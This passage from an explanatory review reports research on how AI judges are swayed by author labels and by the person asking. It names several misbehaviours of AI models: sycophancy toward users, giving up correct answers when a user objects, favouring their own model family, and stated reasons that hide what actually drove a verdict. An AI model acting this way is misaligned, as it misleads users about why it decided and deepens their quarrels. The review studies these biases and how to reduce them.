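| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |

The judges also tended to prefer authors described as old to those described as young, by 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku on stories. Gender made little difference, with shifts of at most 6 points towards women and 4 points towards men. Calling an author Black or white also had small, inconsistent effects. Model developers have worked on gender and racial bias for years, which may be why the models reacted much less to these labels than to education.

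Each judge also had to give a short reason for its verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, none of the reasons mentioned the label. In the larger study, the models never or almost never mentioned a human or machine author, and this was true even of Gemma, whose verdicts on stories shifted by 45 points. The reasons instead cited clarity, completeness and similar qualities, so a user reading them would find nothing suspicious.

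Besides leaving out a label that mattered, a model's reasons can mention one that hardly did. When judging explanations, 46% of Qwen's reasons mentioned the author's ethnicity, although the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts is therefore a much better test of their influence than reading the model's reasons.

The format may be partly responsible, because the prompt listed the verdict before the reason, so the judge had probably already picked a winner when it wrote its reason. DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Claude Sonnet 4 did discuss the author, however, when the label clashed with the position in the text. Such a clash gives a judge something more specific to write about than a plain label such as "human".

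### Labels that name a model

Someone who drafts a post with a chatbot may later ask the same chatbot who won the argument. Earlier studies had found that models favour their own writing, but this may be because that writing is better than other models' or more familiar in style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided the problem of style by using no model-written text. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, each made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7, without being told which model had made each one.

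Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. But most judges liked the same selections, so some of the models had chosen well. Chae and colleagues adjusted for this and for how strict each judge was. With all ten judges included, the average advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.18 points in the main analysis, but it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis let the effect differ from judge to judge. The advantage fell to 0.003 points when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores.

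The bias returned when the judges were told who had made each selection. The researchers paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally, one its own and one by another model, and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and the effect was about the same whether the label was true or false. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six of the judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more under the "other" label.

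The team repeated the test with 90 research proposals that the models had written. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and also raised the novelty score, but it lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1 points.

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested newer models with a much less conspicuous label, the filename. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Popov wrote all four and changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Chen" or "Document_from_ChatGPT". Each model scored each pairing of document and filename 152 times, so even small differences were measurable.

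On average, the name in the filename had little effect on the scores. Compared with human and neutral filenames, chatbot names lowered Sol's scores by 0.09 points and Argon's by 0.20, and raised Sonnet's by 0.12. Sonnet and Argon gave "Chen" about 0.05 points less than "Sergey", Popov's own first name, while Sol scored "Chen" no lower. The effects on individual texts were sometimes larger, but the averages hid them because they went in opposite directions. Argon scored "Chen" 0.24 points above "Sergey" on an answer to an economics exam question and 0.35 points below on an extract from a popular book. Sonnet raised its score for an article about chess by 0.77 points when the filename named a rival company's model.

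Four documents is a small sample, so Popov had the three models write 90 more. All three now scored texts with human names about 0.1 points higher than the same texts with chatbot names. For Sol and Argon, a little over 60% of the variation due to labels was the same across texts. For Sonnet, only 18% was, and the rest depended on which label was paired with which text. Someone who tests a few documents and finds no average bias could therefore still get a biased score on the next one.

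With the neutral filename, Sol and Argon favoured their own model family's texts by 0.34 and 0.55 points, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each writer's quality. Sonnet marked its own family's texts down by 0.28. Chae and colleagues may have found a different result because their selections contained no prose in which a model could recognise its own style. Hiding the label may therefore be enough for a list of ideas but not for a full essay.

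How the text reaches the model also matters. In a small further test, the filename "Document_from_Claude" raised Sonnet's score for the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25 when the text was in the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when the text was in an uploaded file. Results from one set-up may therefore not hold in an ordinary chat window.

### Prestige in peer review

Peer review resembles judging an argument more than scoring stories does, because a reviewer must decide whether the evidence supports the conclusions. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They attached an invented author to each paper and varied the author's university, gender, seniority or publication record.

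All nine models favoured highly ranked universities. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, for example, scored accepted papers higher under the stronger university in 25.2% of comparisons, lower in 7.4%, and the same in the rest. The models also tended to favour senior researchers over undergraduates, and authors with 100 publications in top venues over authors with none. Gender had smaller effects, which differed between models. Some reviews mentioned the university, including one by Gemini that treated the University of Lagos as a sign that the author might lack resources.

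Some models looked almost neutral until the researchers examined the probabilities behind the scores. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. The researchers call the most probable score the hard rating, and the average weighted by probability the soft rating:

$$\text{soft rating} = \sum_i r_i \, P(r_i)$$

Suppose a model gives a paper a 70% chance of a 6 and a 30% chance of a 7 under one university, and 65% and 35% under another. The hard rating, which is the most likely score, is 6 both times, but the soft rating, which is the probability-weighted average, rises from 6.30 to 6.35. On accepted papers, the small model Ministral 8B gave the stronger university a higher hard rating in only 4.3% of comparisons, and 94.2% were ties. With soft ratings, the stronger university was rated higher in 68.6% of comparisons and the weaker one in 26.6%.

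Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that training may hide a preference without removing it. The 68.6% figure measures how often the stronger university was ahead but not by how much, and even a difference of 0.01 counts as a win. The hidden bias may therefore be very consistent but very small. It can still affect users because chatbots' answers are partly random. In the example, the second university would get a 7 in 35 of 100 runs instead of 30.

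In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini ten papers from a leading journal under 40 invented names and four real universities, and collected 402,500 responses. Papers attributed to two less prestigious universities received lower quality scores than those attributed to Harvard and Stanford, by about 1% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. As reviewer, the model also recommended rejecting them slightly more often, in 7.2% of cases instead of 6.7%. Gender and race changed the outcomes by 0.3% or less on average, although a less prestigious university hurt women more than men.

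These were good papers that the journal had already published, so few were close to rejection. The same small penalty might matter more for weaker papers. It probably also matters more in close debates, since a label worth 1% of the score can decide the winner only when the two sides are nearly tied.

### Politicians, parties and forum users

The closest test with famous names on social media is a Spanish study, *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,075 posts on X by three party leaders, with identifying names removed. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, played hundreds of invented citizens and said whether each would support or reject the posts. Every post appeared both with no author and under each leader's name.

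Naming Pedro Sánchez (centre-left) or Alberto Núñez Feijóo (centre-right) lowered support by 0.10 on a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), and naming Santiago Abascal (radical right) lowered it by 0.19. Citizens whom the model placed on the left penalised Sánchez least, and those on the right penalised Feijóo least. On corruption, every name reduced support, perhaps because a politician who denounces corruption invites suspicion.

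The model was imitating voters, who are entitled to dislike a politician, so this doesn't show what it would do as an impartial judge. But the study suggests that a model given a famous name also draws on that person's reputation, which can be out of date. The model's ranking of the leaders matched Spanish opinion surveys better before June 2024, when its training data ended, than afterward. If a debater's reputation has changed since then, the model may base its verdict partly on the old reputation.

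Most people who argue online aren't famous, so a model knows only what the thread shows about them. No study seems to have directly tested the effect of swapping the usernames of two forum debaters. The nearest evidence is about Reddit Answers, a search feature that selects comments to use in its replies. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports that the feature didn't significantly favour users with more karma, Reddit's score for a user's contributions, when all effects were counted together. Users whose comments were selected had roughly twice the karma of others in the same thread, but largely because their comments were already more visible. The feature selected moderators less often than other users. Selecting comments for a search result is a different task from naming a winner, but the finding suggests that vote counts in a pasted thread may matter more than usernames.

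A username that contains "MD" or a party slogan also gives the model much the same information as the labels in these experiments, and so does a sentence that begins "As an economist". These cues are part of the conversation, so they are harder to isolate than a line added to a prompt. The text itself can also reveal who wrote it. GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers in Howell and colleagues' study before the researchers altered the titles and abstracts. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) shows that models can infer the party of debate.org users from their arguments. Removing the label, a remedy discussed in a later section, therefore won't always hide the author's side.

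In an ordinary forum dispute, an unfamiliar username probably has little effect on the model's verdict, but a famous name, a political affiliation or a claim of expertise probably changes some close verdicts. This prediction is extrapolated from experiments on stories, policy texts and scientific papers. None of them tested a long exchange between two people, which would give the model much more to judge by than a label.

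### Is expertise legitimate evidence?

An obvious reply to all this is that a sensible judge should care who is speaking. If a doctor and a stranger disagree about a drug, the doctor is more likely to be right. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out that traditional ways of evaluating arguments ignore the reliability of the source, while Bayesian reasoning can take it into account. In odds form, Bayes' rule says how much a report $R$ should change our confidence in a claim $C$:

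$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\neg C \mid R)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \neg C)}$$

In the Mill Road example, before the county published its figures, a poster might have reported that crashes also fell on roads with no new speed limit. We start by giving this claim a 50% chance of being true. A traffic engineer with access to the records would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so the odds become 9 to 1 and we should be 90% confident. For an anonymous poster, the figures might be 60% and 40%, so the odds would be 1.5 to 1 and we should be 60% confident. The engineer's word deserves more weight because nobody else in the thread can check the records.

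But B's original objection, that one good year on one road could be luck, is just as good whether it comes from an engineer, a stranger, or someone who is only trying to waste A's time, because everyone can see from the thread that a comparison with other roads is missing. Knowing who the author is helps us decide whether the reported facts are true, but not whether those facts, if true, would support the conclusion.

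Judges therefore need to give separate verdicts on whether a claim is likely to be true and whether the argument is good. Loi makes a similar distinction between claims that a judge can verify and claims that it has to take on trust, and argues that the models conflated separate questions. When a model marks an argument down because the Social Democrats wouldn't normally make it, the model is using a judgment about authenticity to score the argument's strength.

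A Bayesian might say that a strong argument is one that should change our confidence in its conclusion, which would make the reliability of the source part of the argument's strength. Even then, the judge can report separately whether the conclusion follows from the premises and how credible the premises are. Users would then know whether an expert won by reasoning better or by being more believable. An expert who writes only "in my experience this never works" may well be right, but gives the other side almost nothing to answer.

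Howell and colleagues reject the defence that prestige is evidence of quality, because the papers in their experiment were identical and the university's name therefore carried no information about quality. But the model couldn't know that the names were assigned at random. In real life, a university's name might be evidence of things the paper doesn't show, such as how carefully the laboratory kept its records. A small effect is therefore not necessarily irrational.

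But this defence covers only some of the results. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, labels shifted verdicts more for short stories (about 23 points on average) than for factual explanations (about 18), even though a story makes no factual claims that a reader has to take on trust, so the author's education is poor evidence of its quality. The nationality results are also hard to defend, because an argument for Taiwan's independence is no less sound when its author is Chinese.

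A judge that uses reputation as evidence also needs accurate beliefs about what reputation indicates. Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, invent CVs for their fictional authors. It gave tenure (a permanent post) far more often to those at the prestigious universities, although in the United States tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. A model with such beliefs may give prestige the wrong weight even when it is relevant.

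The right weight is especially hard to judge when an author argues against their own apparent interests. An environmental group that concedes a benefit of nuclear power may deserve extra trust, because it could lose support by doing so. But Loi notes that an unexpected position doesn't prove that the author's change of mind is genuine or that they lost anything by it. Admitting a weakness is also a well-known persuasive technique. A judge would need to know something about the circumstances before raising its confidence, and a name in a prompt doesn't provide that information.

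The University of Zurich's summary of the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, advises asking the same question with and without the source. If the answers differ, the user knows that the label mattered, but not which answer to believe. It also helps to ask first which side argued better, without giving names, and then which factual claims are likely to be true, giving any relevant credentials that the user has checked. Checking matters because anyone can write "as a doctor" in a forum post, and the models in these experiments often changed their verdicts in response to labels that the researchers had made up.

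## Does the model side with the person who asks?

Models often favour the asker, but just revealing which side the asker is on seems to matter less than one might expect. Askers gain more by describing the dispute themselves or by objecting to a verdict they don't like.

Suppose A, from the Mill Road thread, asks a chatbot who won. A can write "I" instead of "A", which reveals whose side the asker is on. Instead of pasting in the thread, A can also describe it from memory as a chat with someone who kept demanding statistics. If the verdict still goes to B, A can object, while B isn't there to answer. These advantages need separate tests because fixing one may not fix the others. For example, changing "I" back to "A" would hide who is asking but wouldn't correct a one-sided account.

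### Objecting to the verdict

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether a counterargument is more persuasive to a model when it comes from the user. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 answered multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and explained their reasoning. For each model, the researchers collected questions on which another model gave a different answer. The first model was right on roughly half of these, and the other model was right on the rest.

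The first model then received the other's full reasoning in one of two ways. In one, the reasoning came as the user's next message, with a request to take it into account and choose a final answer. In the other, a fresh prompt contained the question and both answers, with a request to choose the more accurate one. The table shows how often each model gave up a correct answer.

| Model | User objects | Side by side |
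|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% |

Seven of the eight models gave up correct answers more often when the user objected than when they compared the two side by side, though the difference for DeepSeek-V3 was not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini gave them up more often in the side-by-side comparison.

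Giving way to objections would be a good thing if models did it only when they were wrong. They did change wrong answers more often than right ones, but the gap was modest. Let $w$ be the share of wrong answers that a model gives up and $r$ the share of right ones. If the objector is right half the time, then the chance that the objector is right, given that the model has changed its answer, is

$$P = \frac{w}{w + r}$$

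The next table applies this formula to the averages across the eight models.

| How the other answer arrived | Model adopts it | $r$ | $w$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% | 64% |
| Formal message, full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% | 59% |
| Formal message, answer only | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% | 66% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is..." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% | 60% |
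| "The answer should be..." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% | 55% |

Models gave in to a bare "The answer should be C" 84.5% of the time, far more often than to a full argument. The user was right in only about 55% of those cases. When a formal request asked the models to assess the same answer, they gave in only 24.1% of the time. The models may have treated "should be" as a correction from someone with the answer key. A user who tells a chatbot "No, I won that argument" sends a similar message without having an answer key.

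The quality of the user's reasoning made some difference. Another model gave each argument in 319 pairs a score out of 25. The user's argument scored 0.9 points higher on average than the opposing one when it succeeded, and 2.6 points lower when it failed. But the models' explanations are a poor guide to why they changed their answers. Kim and Khashabi report that the models seldom apologised and instead altered or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer.

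*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most studies of this kind report a single flip rate, the share of answers that change under pressure. A flip rate alone can't distinguish a model that gives in to everyone from one that corrects its mistakes. The problem is worse for quarrels, which usually have no answer key to help separate the two. The lack of an answer key may also make verdicts on quarrels easier to overturn, but an experiment with multiple-choice questions can't test this.

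An objection can also be justified, for example when the model has mixed up who wrote which post. Kim and Khashabi advise starting a new session and presenting the disagreement as something to evaluate. In a quarrel, the user would add the missing fact to the transcript and ask again, without mentioning that they disliked the first verdict.

### Being one of the parties

Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, tested what happens when the model is told only that the asker is one of the parties. They described a bet between the user and a friend who had given different answers to a factual question, then asked who won. The 100 questions, such as how many ribs people have, came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. The user had the correct answer in half the prompts and was mentioned first in half, and each model judged every version 50 times.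 Because the user was right half the time, a perfect judge would pick the user in 50% of the bets.

| Model | User right, named first | User right, named last | User wrong, named first | User wrong, named last | User wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.6% | 83.9% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 43% |
| Mistral Large | 80.1% | 89.0% | 4.9% | 7.0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 85.2% | 17.9% | 24.5% | 53% |
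| Gemini 2.5 | 89.0% | 99.0% | 12.5% | 23.9% | 56% |

GPT-4o and Gemini favoured the user, while Claude and Mistral favoured the friend. Claude misjudged about 17% of the bets that the user should have won, but only 3% of those that the friend should have won. Ben Natan and Tsur call this "moral remorse" and suggest that training for fairness makes some models overcompensate when siding with the user would harm someone else, though they acknowledge that this is a guess. The models could reply only "You" or "Friend", so a preference for one of those words, like the preference for certain labels that Liu, Liu and He found in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, would produce the same numbers.

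The overcorrection disappeared when agreeing with the user no longer meant ruling against someone else. In another version, the prompt gave only one answer and asked either "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" All four models leaned towards the user, although one model's lean was within the margin of error. "Which of us is right?" may therefore be a safer question than "Am I right?", at least with some models.

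All four models picked the user as the winner more often when the user's answer came last, and this effect added to any favouritism. Gemini gave the user 51% of the bets when the user's answer came first and 61% when it came last. People describing a quarrel may well finish with their own position, so they could benefit from both effects without meaning to.

These effects are small compared with those of objecting, but the questions had definite answers that the models mostly knew. Real disputes leave more room for favouritism. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) used 60 fuller disputes with an account from each party. The next section covers their results and the failure of prompts that tell a model not to be sycophantic.

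### Hearing only one side

When someone asks a model about a private quarrel, the model usually has only that person's account. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far 11 models follow whichever account they get. The researchers started with 1,591 posts from Reddit's AmITheAsshole forum whose writers the forum had judged not at fault. GPT-4o then rewrote each post from the point of view of the person at fault. In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother after an insult, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to call her daughter young and stupid. Each model judged every version separately and could answer only that the narrator was or wasn't at fault.

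On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of the pairs. The figure was 15% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-4o. For the seven models with downloadable weights, it ranged from 49% to 68%.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models affirm whichever side the user presents, whereas a person would endorse only one. That is true of a person who has read both versions, but someone who had read only the mother's might clear her too, because it explains her reasons and omits some of her daughter's. Part of the 48% may therefore be a reasonable response to two different accounts.

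General leniency would also raise the figure. A judge that cleared 70% of narrators at random would clear both people in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs. A judge that blamed every narrator would get a perfect score of 0% but be just as useless. A low score therefore means little unless we also know how often the model blamed both people.

The slant of the story seems to matter more than whether it is told in the first person. When the researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, GPT-4o still cleared both people in 35% of pairs, compared with 40% before, and the figure for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 67% to 68%. *What Did They Mean?* (2026), a smaller study of ambiguous social situations, reports a bigger difference. Models aligned with the narrator in 13 of 36 first-person cases and 7 of 36 third-person cases, but a gap of six replies could easily be chance. In the same study, 63 of the 72 replies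 used words like "maybe" but still centred on one favoured interpretation, so cautious wording doesn't mean that a model has given the other side much weight.

Models may treat the asker more gently when they don't have to give a verdict. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 posts from the same forum, both with a request to assess the narrator's actions and on their own, as if the user had written them. One post came from a juror who had recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the jury towards a conviction. The reply described this as highly unethical when the prompt asked about "the narrator", but when the juror was the user, the reply suggested that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

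When they addressed the user, the models left out between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the criticisms they had made of the narrator. GPT-5 left out 40.6%. Changes in the other direction were much rarer, and Claude made none. Only one of the two prompts asked for an assessment, though, which may explain some of the difference. People often leave out criticism that nobody has asked for. Askers who want a verdict should therefore ask for one explicitly instead of waiting to see whether the model objects to their story.

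### Mood, memory and chat apps

People often turn to a chatbot about a quarrel while they are still upset. Li and colleagues added a line to the model's instructions saying that the user had recently been feeling lonely, distressed, joyful or one of four other emotions. All seven models withheld criticism more often as a result. Loneliness had the largest average effect, at 12.9 percentage points, followed by distress at 10.3, but even joy raised the rate by 7.8. Any mention of feelings therefore seems to soften the verdict, and bad feelings soften it somewhat more. The effect was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 17 to 25 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate changed little when the emotion was mentioned in its instructions, but rose by 16 points when the user said they were distressed.

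When users posted unpopular opinions instead of quarrels, negative emotions mostly pushed the models into taking no position. GPT-4o moved from disagreement to no stance 63 percentage points more often when the user was angry than without the emotion. That figure covers fewer than 40 posts because GPT-4o had disagreed with so few, but other models showed the same tendency.

Chatbots can also store facts about their users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students. They gave models either the full history or a profile summarizing it, and asked for advice on AmITheAsshole posts. With the profile, agreement with the poster rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable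 even after an invented conversation unrelated to any real user, so a long chat may have some effect by itself. The students hadn't written the posts, and a profile might have more effect in a quarrel that involves the person it describes.

The results of all these tests may differ from what ordinary users get. Researchers usually send prompts from their own software through a programming interface, while most people use a chat app, where the company adds instructions that users don't see. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran parts of *ELEPHANT* both ways on four newer models. The table shows how often replies counted as sycophantic across four measures: validating the asker, avoiding being direct, accepting the asker's framing, and clearing both people in a pair.

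| Model | Programming interface | Chat app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

The differences largely held up when the researchers repeated the app prompts in new conversations. The most important measure for verdicts is how often a model clears both people, and it moved in opposite directions for different models. ChatGPT cleared both 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the programming interface, while DeepSeek did so in 43.0% of pairs in the app and 82.3% through the interface. Klem and Peters suggest that app instructions promote warmth, and that DeepSeek's reversal may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. But the same company makes both versions of DeepSeek, so culture alone can't explain the difference. Until someone identifies the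 cause, a good result through a programming interface is weak evidence of how the app with the same name will behave.

### What validation does to a quarrel

A verdict in the asker's favour can make the quarrel harder to settle. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot endorsed some people's behaviour and disapproved of others'. Those whose behaviour it endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

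Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit and read a single reply. The effects were larger, perhaps because it's easier to change someone's mind about an imagined quarrel. In a message to the other person, 50% of those who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one. The endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

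How right people felt and how willing they were to make amends depended on whether the reply took their side. A warm, human tone made no significant difference, and neither did telling them that the reply came from a person.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how either differs from a balanced reply. The instructions for the live chats, given in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), required one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the gap may therefore come from the second chatbot being too harsh. The participants' real conflicts also had no known answer, so some participants may have done nothing wrong and had no need to apologise.

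Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. If so, the evasive replies that Li and colleagues found could have much the same effect as open agreement. An asker who isn't told they are wrong may tell the other person that the chatbot agreed.

Users are unlikely to notice the problem. Many participants described the endorsing chatbot as objective or fair. Participants also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Developers train models partly on ratings like these. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues examined three collections of rated replies to advice questions and found that 38% of the preferred replies validated the asker, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The gap is small, but training on many such choices could push a model towards the asker's side.

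### Is Reddit a fair standard?

Several of these results depend on verdicts from the forum AmITheAsshole. Cheng and colleagues report that models cleared the asker in 51% of posts where the forum had blamed them, against 0% for people. The figure for people is 0% because the researchers picked only posts with that verdict, so it doesn't measure how people judge. A new group of readers shown the same posts would have cleared some of the askers too. The selection also means that every disagreement with the forum, whatever the reason, counts as favouring the asker.

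The forum also has its own norms. Its members write in English and are mostly Western, and people elsewhere might have quite different views on whether someone has a duty to help a relative or lend money. Cheng and colleagues partly address this concern by reporting similar results with paid crowd workers' judgments as the baseline.

Reddit's readers also hear only the asker's side, so their verdict can't establish what happened or whether the asker was at fault, which is what matters to the other person in the quarrel. But it does show how people react to the same text the model receives, so it is a reasonable benchmark for whether a model is unusually lenient.

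The paired posts in *ELEPHANT* and the comparison of narrator and user by Li and colleagues avoid the forum's norms by comparing a model with itself. But a model can be consistent and still judge wrongly. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 blamed 94% of narrators when the prompt asked for an assessment, while the small model Qwen 2.5 7B blamed 58%. If Claude was too harsh, some of the criticism it later withheld from users may have been unfair.

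### Tact

Some of what researchers count as sycophancy may be politeness. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) examined replies in which people and models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, told AmITheAsshole posters they were in the wrong. The researchers scored each reply for receptiveness, or how much it acknowledged the poster's view and softened its disagreement. More receptive replies also tended to score higher on the usual measures of sycophancy, with a correlation of 0.64.

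GPT-5.6 Terra was asked to rewrite the human comments more receptively without changing the verdict, to test whether tact itself raised the sycophancy scores. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet the scores rose sharply. A reply can therefore count as sycophantic even when it clearly tells the asker they were wrong.

This weakens the totals that Klem and Peters report, because validation and indirectness overlap heavily with tact. It doesn't affect the measure of how often a model clears both people, which records only the verdict. Some gentle replies are still a problem, because an indirect answer can be so vague that the asker never learns the verdict.

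In another experiment, 200 people compared original replies with more receptive versions that reached the same verdict. They rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the rewritten model replies only 0.13 points higher, probably because the models' original replies were already fairly polite. They also expected the asker to be more likely to listen to the receptive versions, even when they thought the asker was wrong. The participants were onlookers, and the person being criticized might react differently.

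Simply prompting a model to be more receptive can also make it defer more to the asker. Isley and colleagues avoided this by first anchoring the model to its independent judgment. Its replies then became much more receptive without giving way on the substance. In the Mill Road quarrel, such a reply to A would still state that B had the better argument, but would also acknowledge that B's endless requests for figures must have been exasperating.

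## What does hiding the participants' identities do to the verdict?

If a verdict can change depending on who is asking, hiding the asker's identity works much better than telling the model to ignore it. That instruction often fails and can bias the verdict against the asker. Hiding the debaters' identities is harder, because the newest models can sometimes recognise a frequent poster from a single comment. Even a blind verdict can depend on the order of the posts, and hiding identities may remove information that a fair judge would want.

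### Telling the model to ignore the asker

Christian and Mazor wrote their 60 disputes so that only the asker and the order would change. The disputes cover 15 kinds of conflict, including overhanging trees, shared flats, loans, inheritance and child custody. Each dispute has one set of facts and two accounts of them. In one, a person who cleans up straight after cooking complains about a roommate, and the roommate complains about living with someone so strict.

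Every prompt contained both accounts in full, one headed "My side of the story" and the other "Their side of the story". The model chose a side by answering "You" or "Them". Either party could be the asker and either account could come first, so each dispute had four versions, for a total of 240 prompts. Unlike the paired Reddit posts in *ELEPHANT*, these prompts always gave both sides, so a change in verdict couldn't be due to the model hearing a different story.

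The researchers measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before it converts them into probabilities. The gap between two words' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them:

$$\text{logit}(\text{You}) - \text{logit}(\text{Them}) = \ln \frac{P(\text{You})}{P(\text{Them})}$$

A gap of 0 logits means both answers are equally likely, 2.2 means odds of about 9 to 1, and 4.6 means about 99 to 1. Christian and Mazor measured how much more the model supported party A when A was asking than when B was asking. A judge that went only by the content would score 0. The average difference was 16.10 logits for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and 9.34 for GPT-4.1, from 2025. If GPT-4.1 had no other reason to prefer either side, a difference of 9.34 would mean a 99% chance of siding with A when A asked and a 1% chance when B asked.

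Qwen leaned towards the asker in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 leaned against the asker in a minority of them, so its average understates how much the asker mattered in individual cases.

These figures don't measure how many verdicts changed. Going from 99% to 99.99% adds 4.6 logits without changing the answer, and models that have to answer in one word often give extreme probabilities. A habit of writing "You" rather than "Them" would also look like favouring the asker, as in Ben Natan and Tsur's bets. But a fixed habit can't be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't make GPT-4.1 lean against the asker in some disputes.

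Christian and Mazor then added one of three instructions to the prompt. The table shows the remaining effect in logits, where a positive number favours the asker.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.10 | 9.34 |
| Don't be sycophantic or biased in my favour | over 11 | −5.94 |
| Ignore the fact that one party is me | over 11 | 2.5 to 6.6 |
| Answer as if you didn't know which party was me | over 11 | 2.5 to 6.6 |

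No instruction brought either model close to neutral. Asking GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it significantly biased against the asker, so someone who added that request out of fairness would have damaged their own case. To follow any of these instructions, a model has to work out what it would have answered without the information. People are bad at this too. Once they know how something turned out, they can't accurately judge what they would have expected, even when paid to try.

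### Asking a copy that doesn't know

People can't forget who is asking, but a new conversation with the same model starts without that information. Christian and Mazor replaced the two headings with "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", using random letters, and gave the dispute to the model in a new conversation. They also swapped the letters and the order. The model couldn't favour the asker because nothing in the prompt showed which person that was.

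The researchers then put the copy's verdict into the original conversation, where the model did know who was asking, and let it give a final answer. Both models usually followed the copy, and the remaining favouritism was much smaller than with instructions alone, though still statistically significant. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when it ruled for the asker and 76% when it ruled against. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. (Christian and Mazor also give an overall rate of 85% for Qwen, which is lower than both, so these figures must cover different sets of prompts.)

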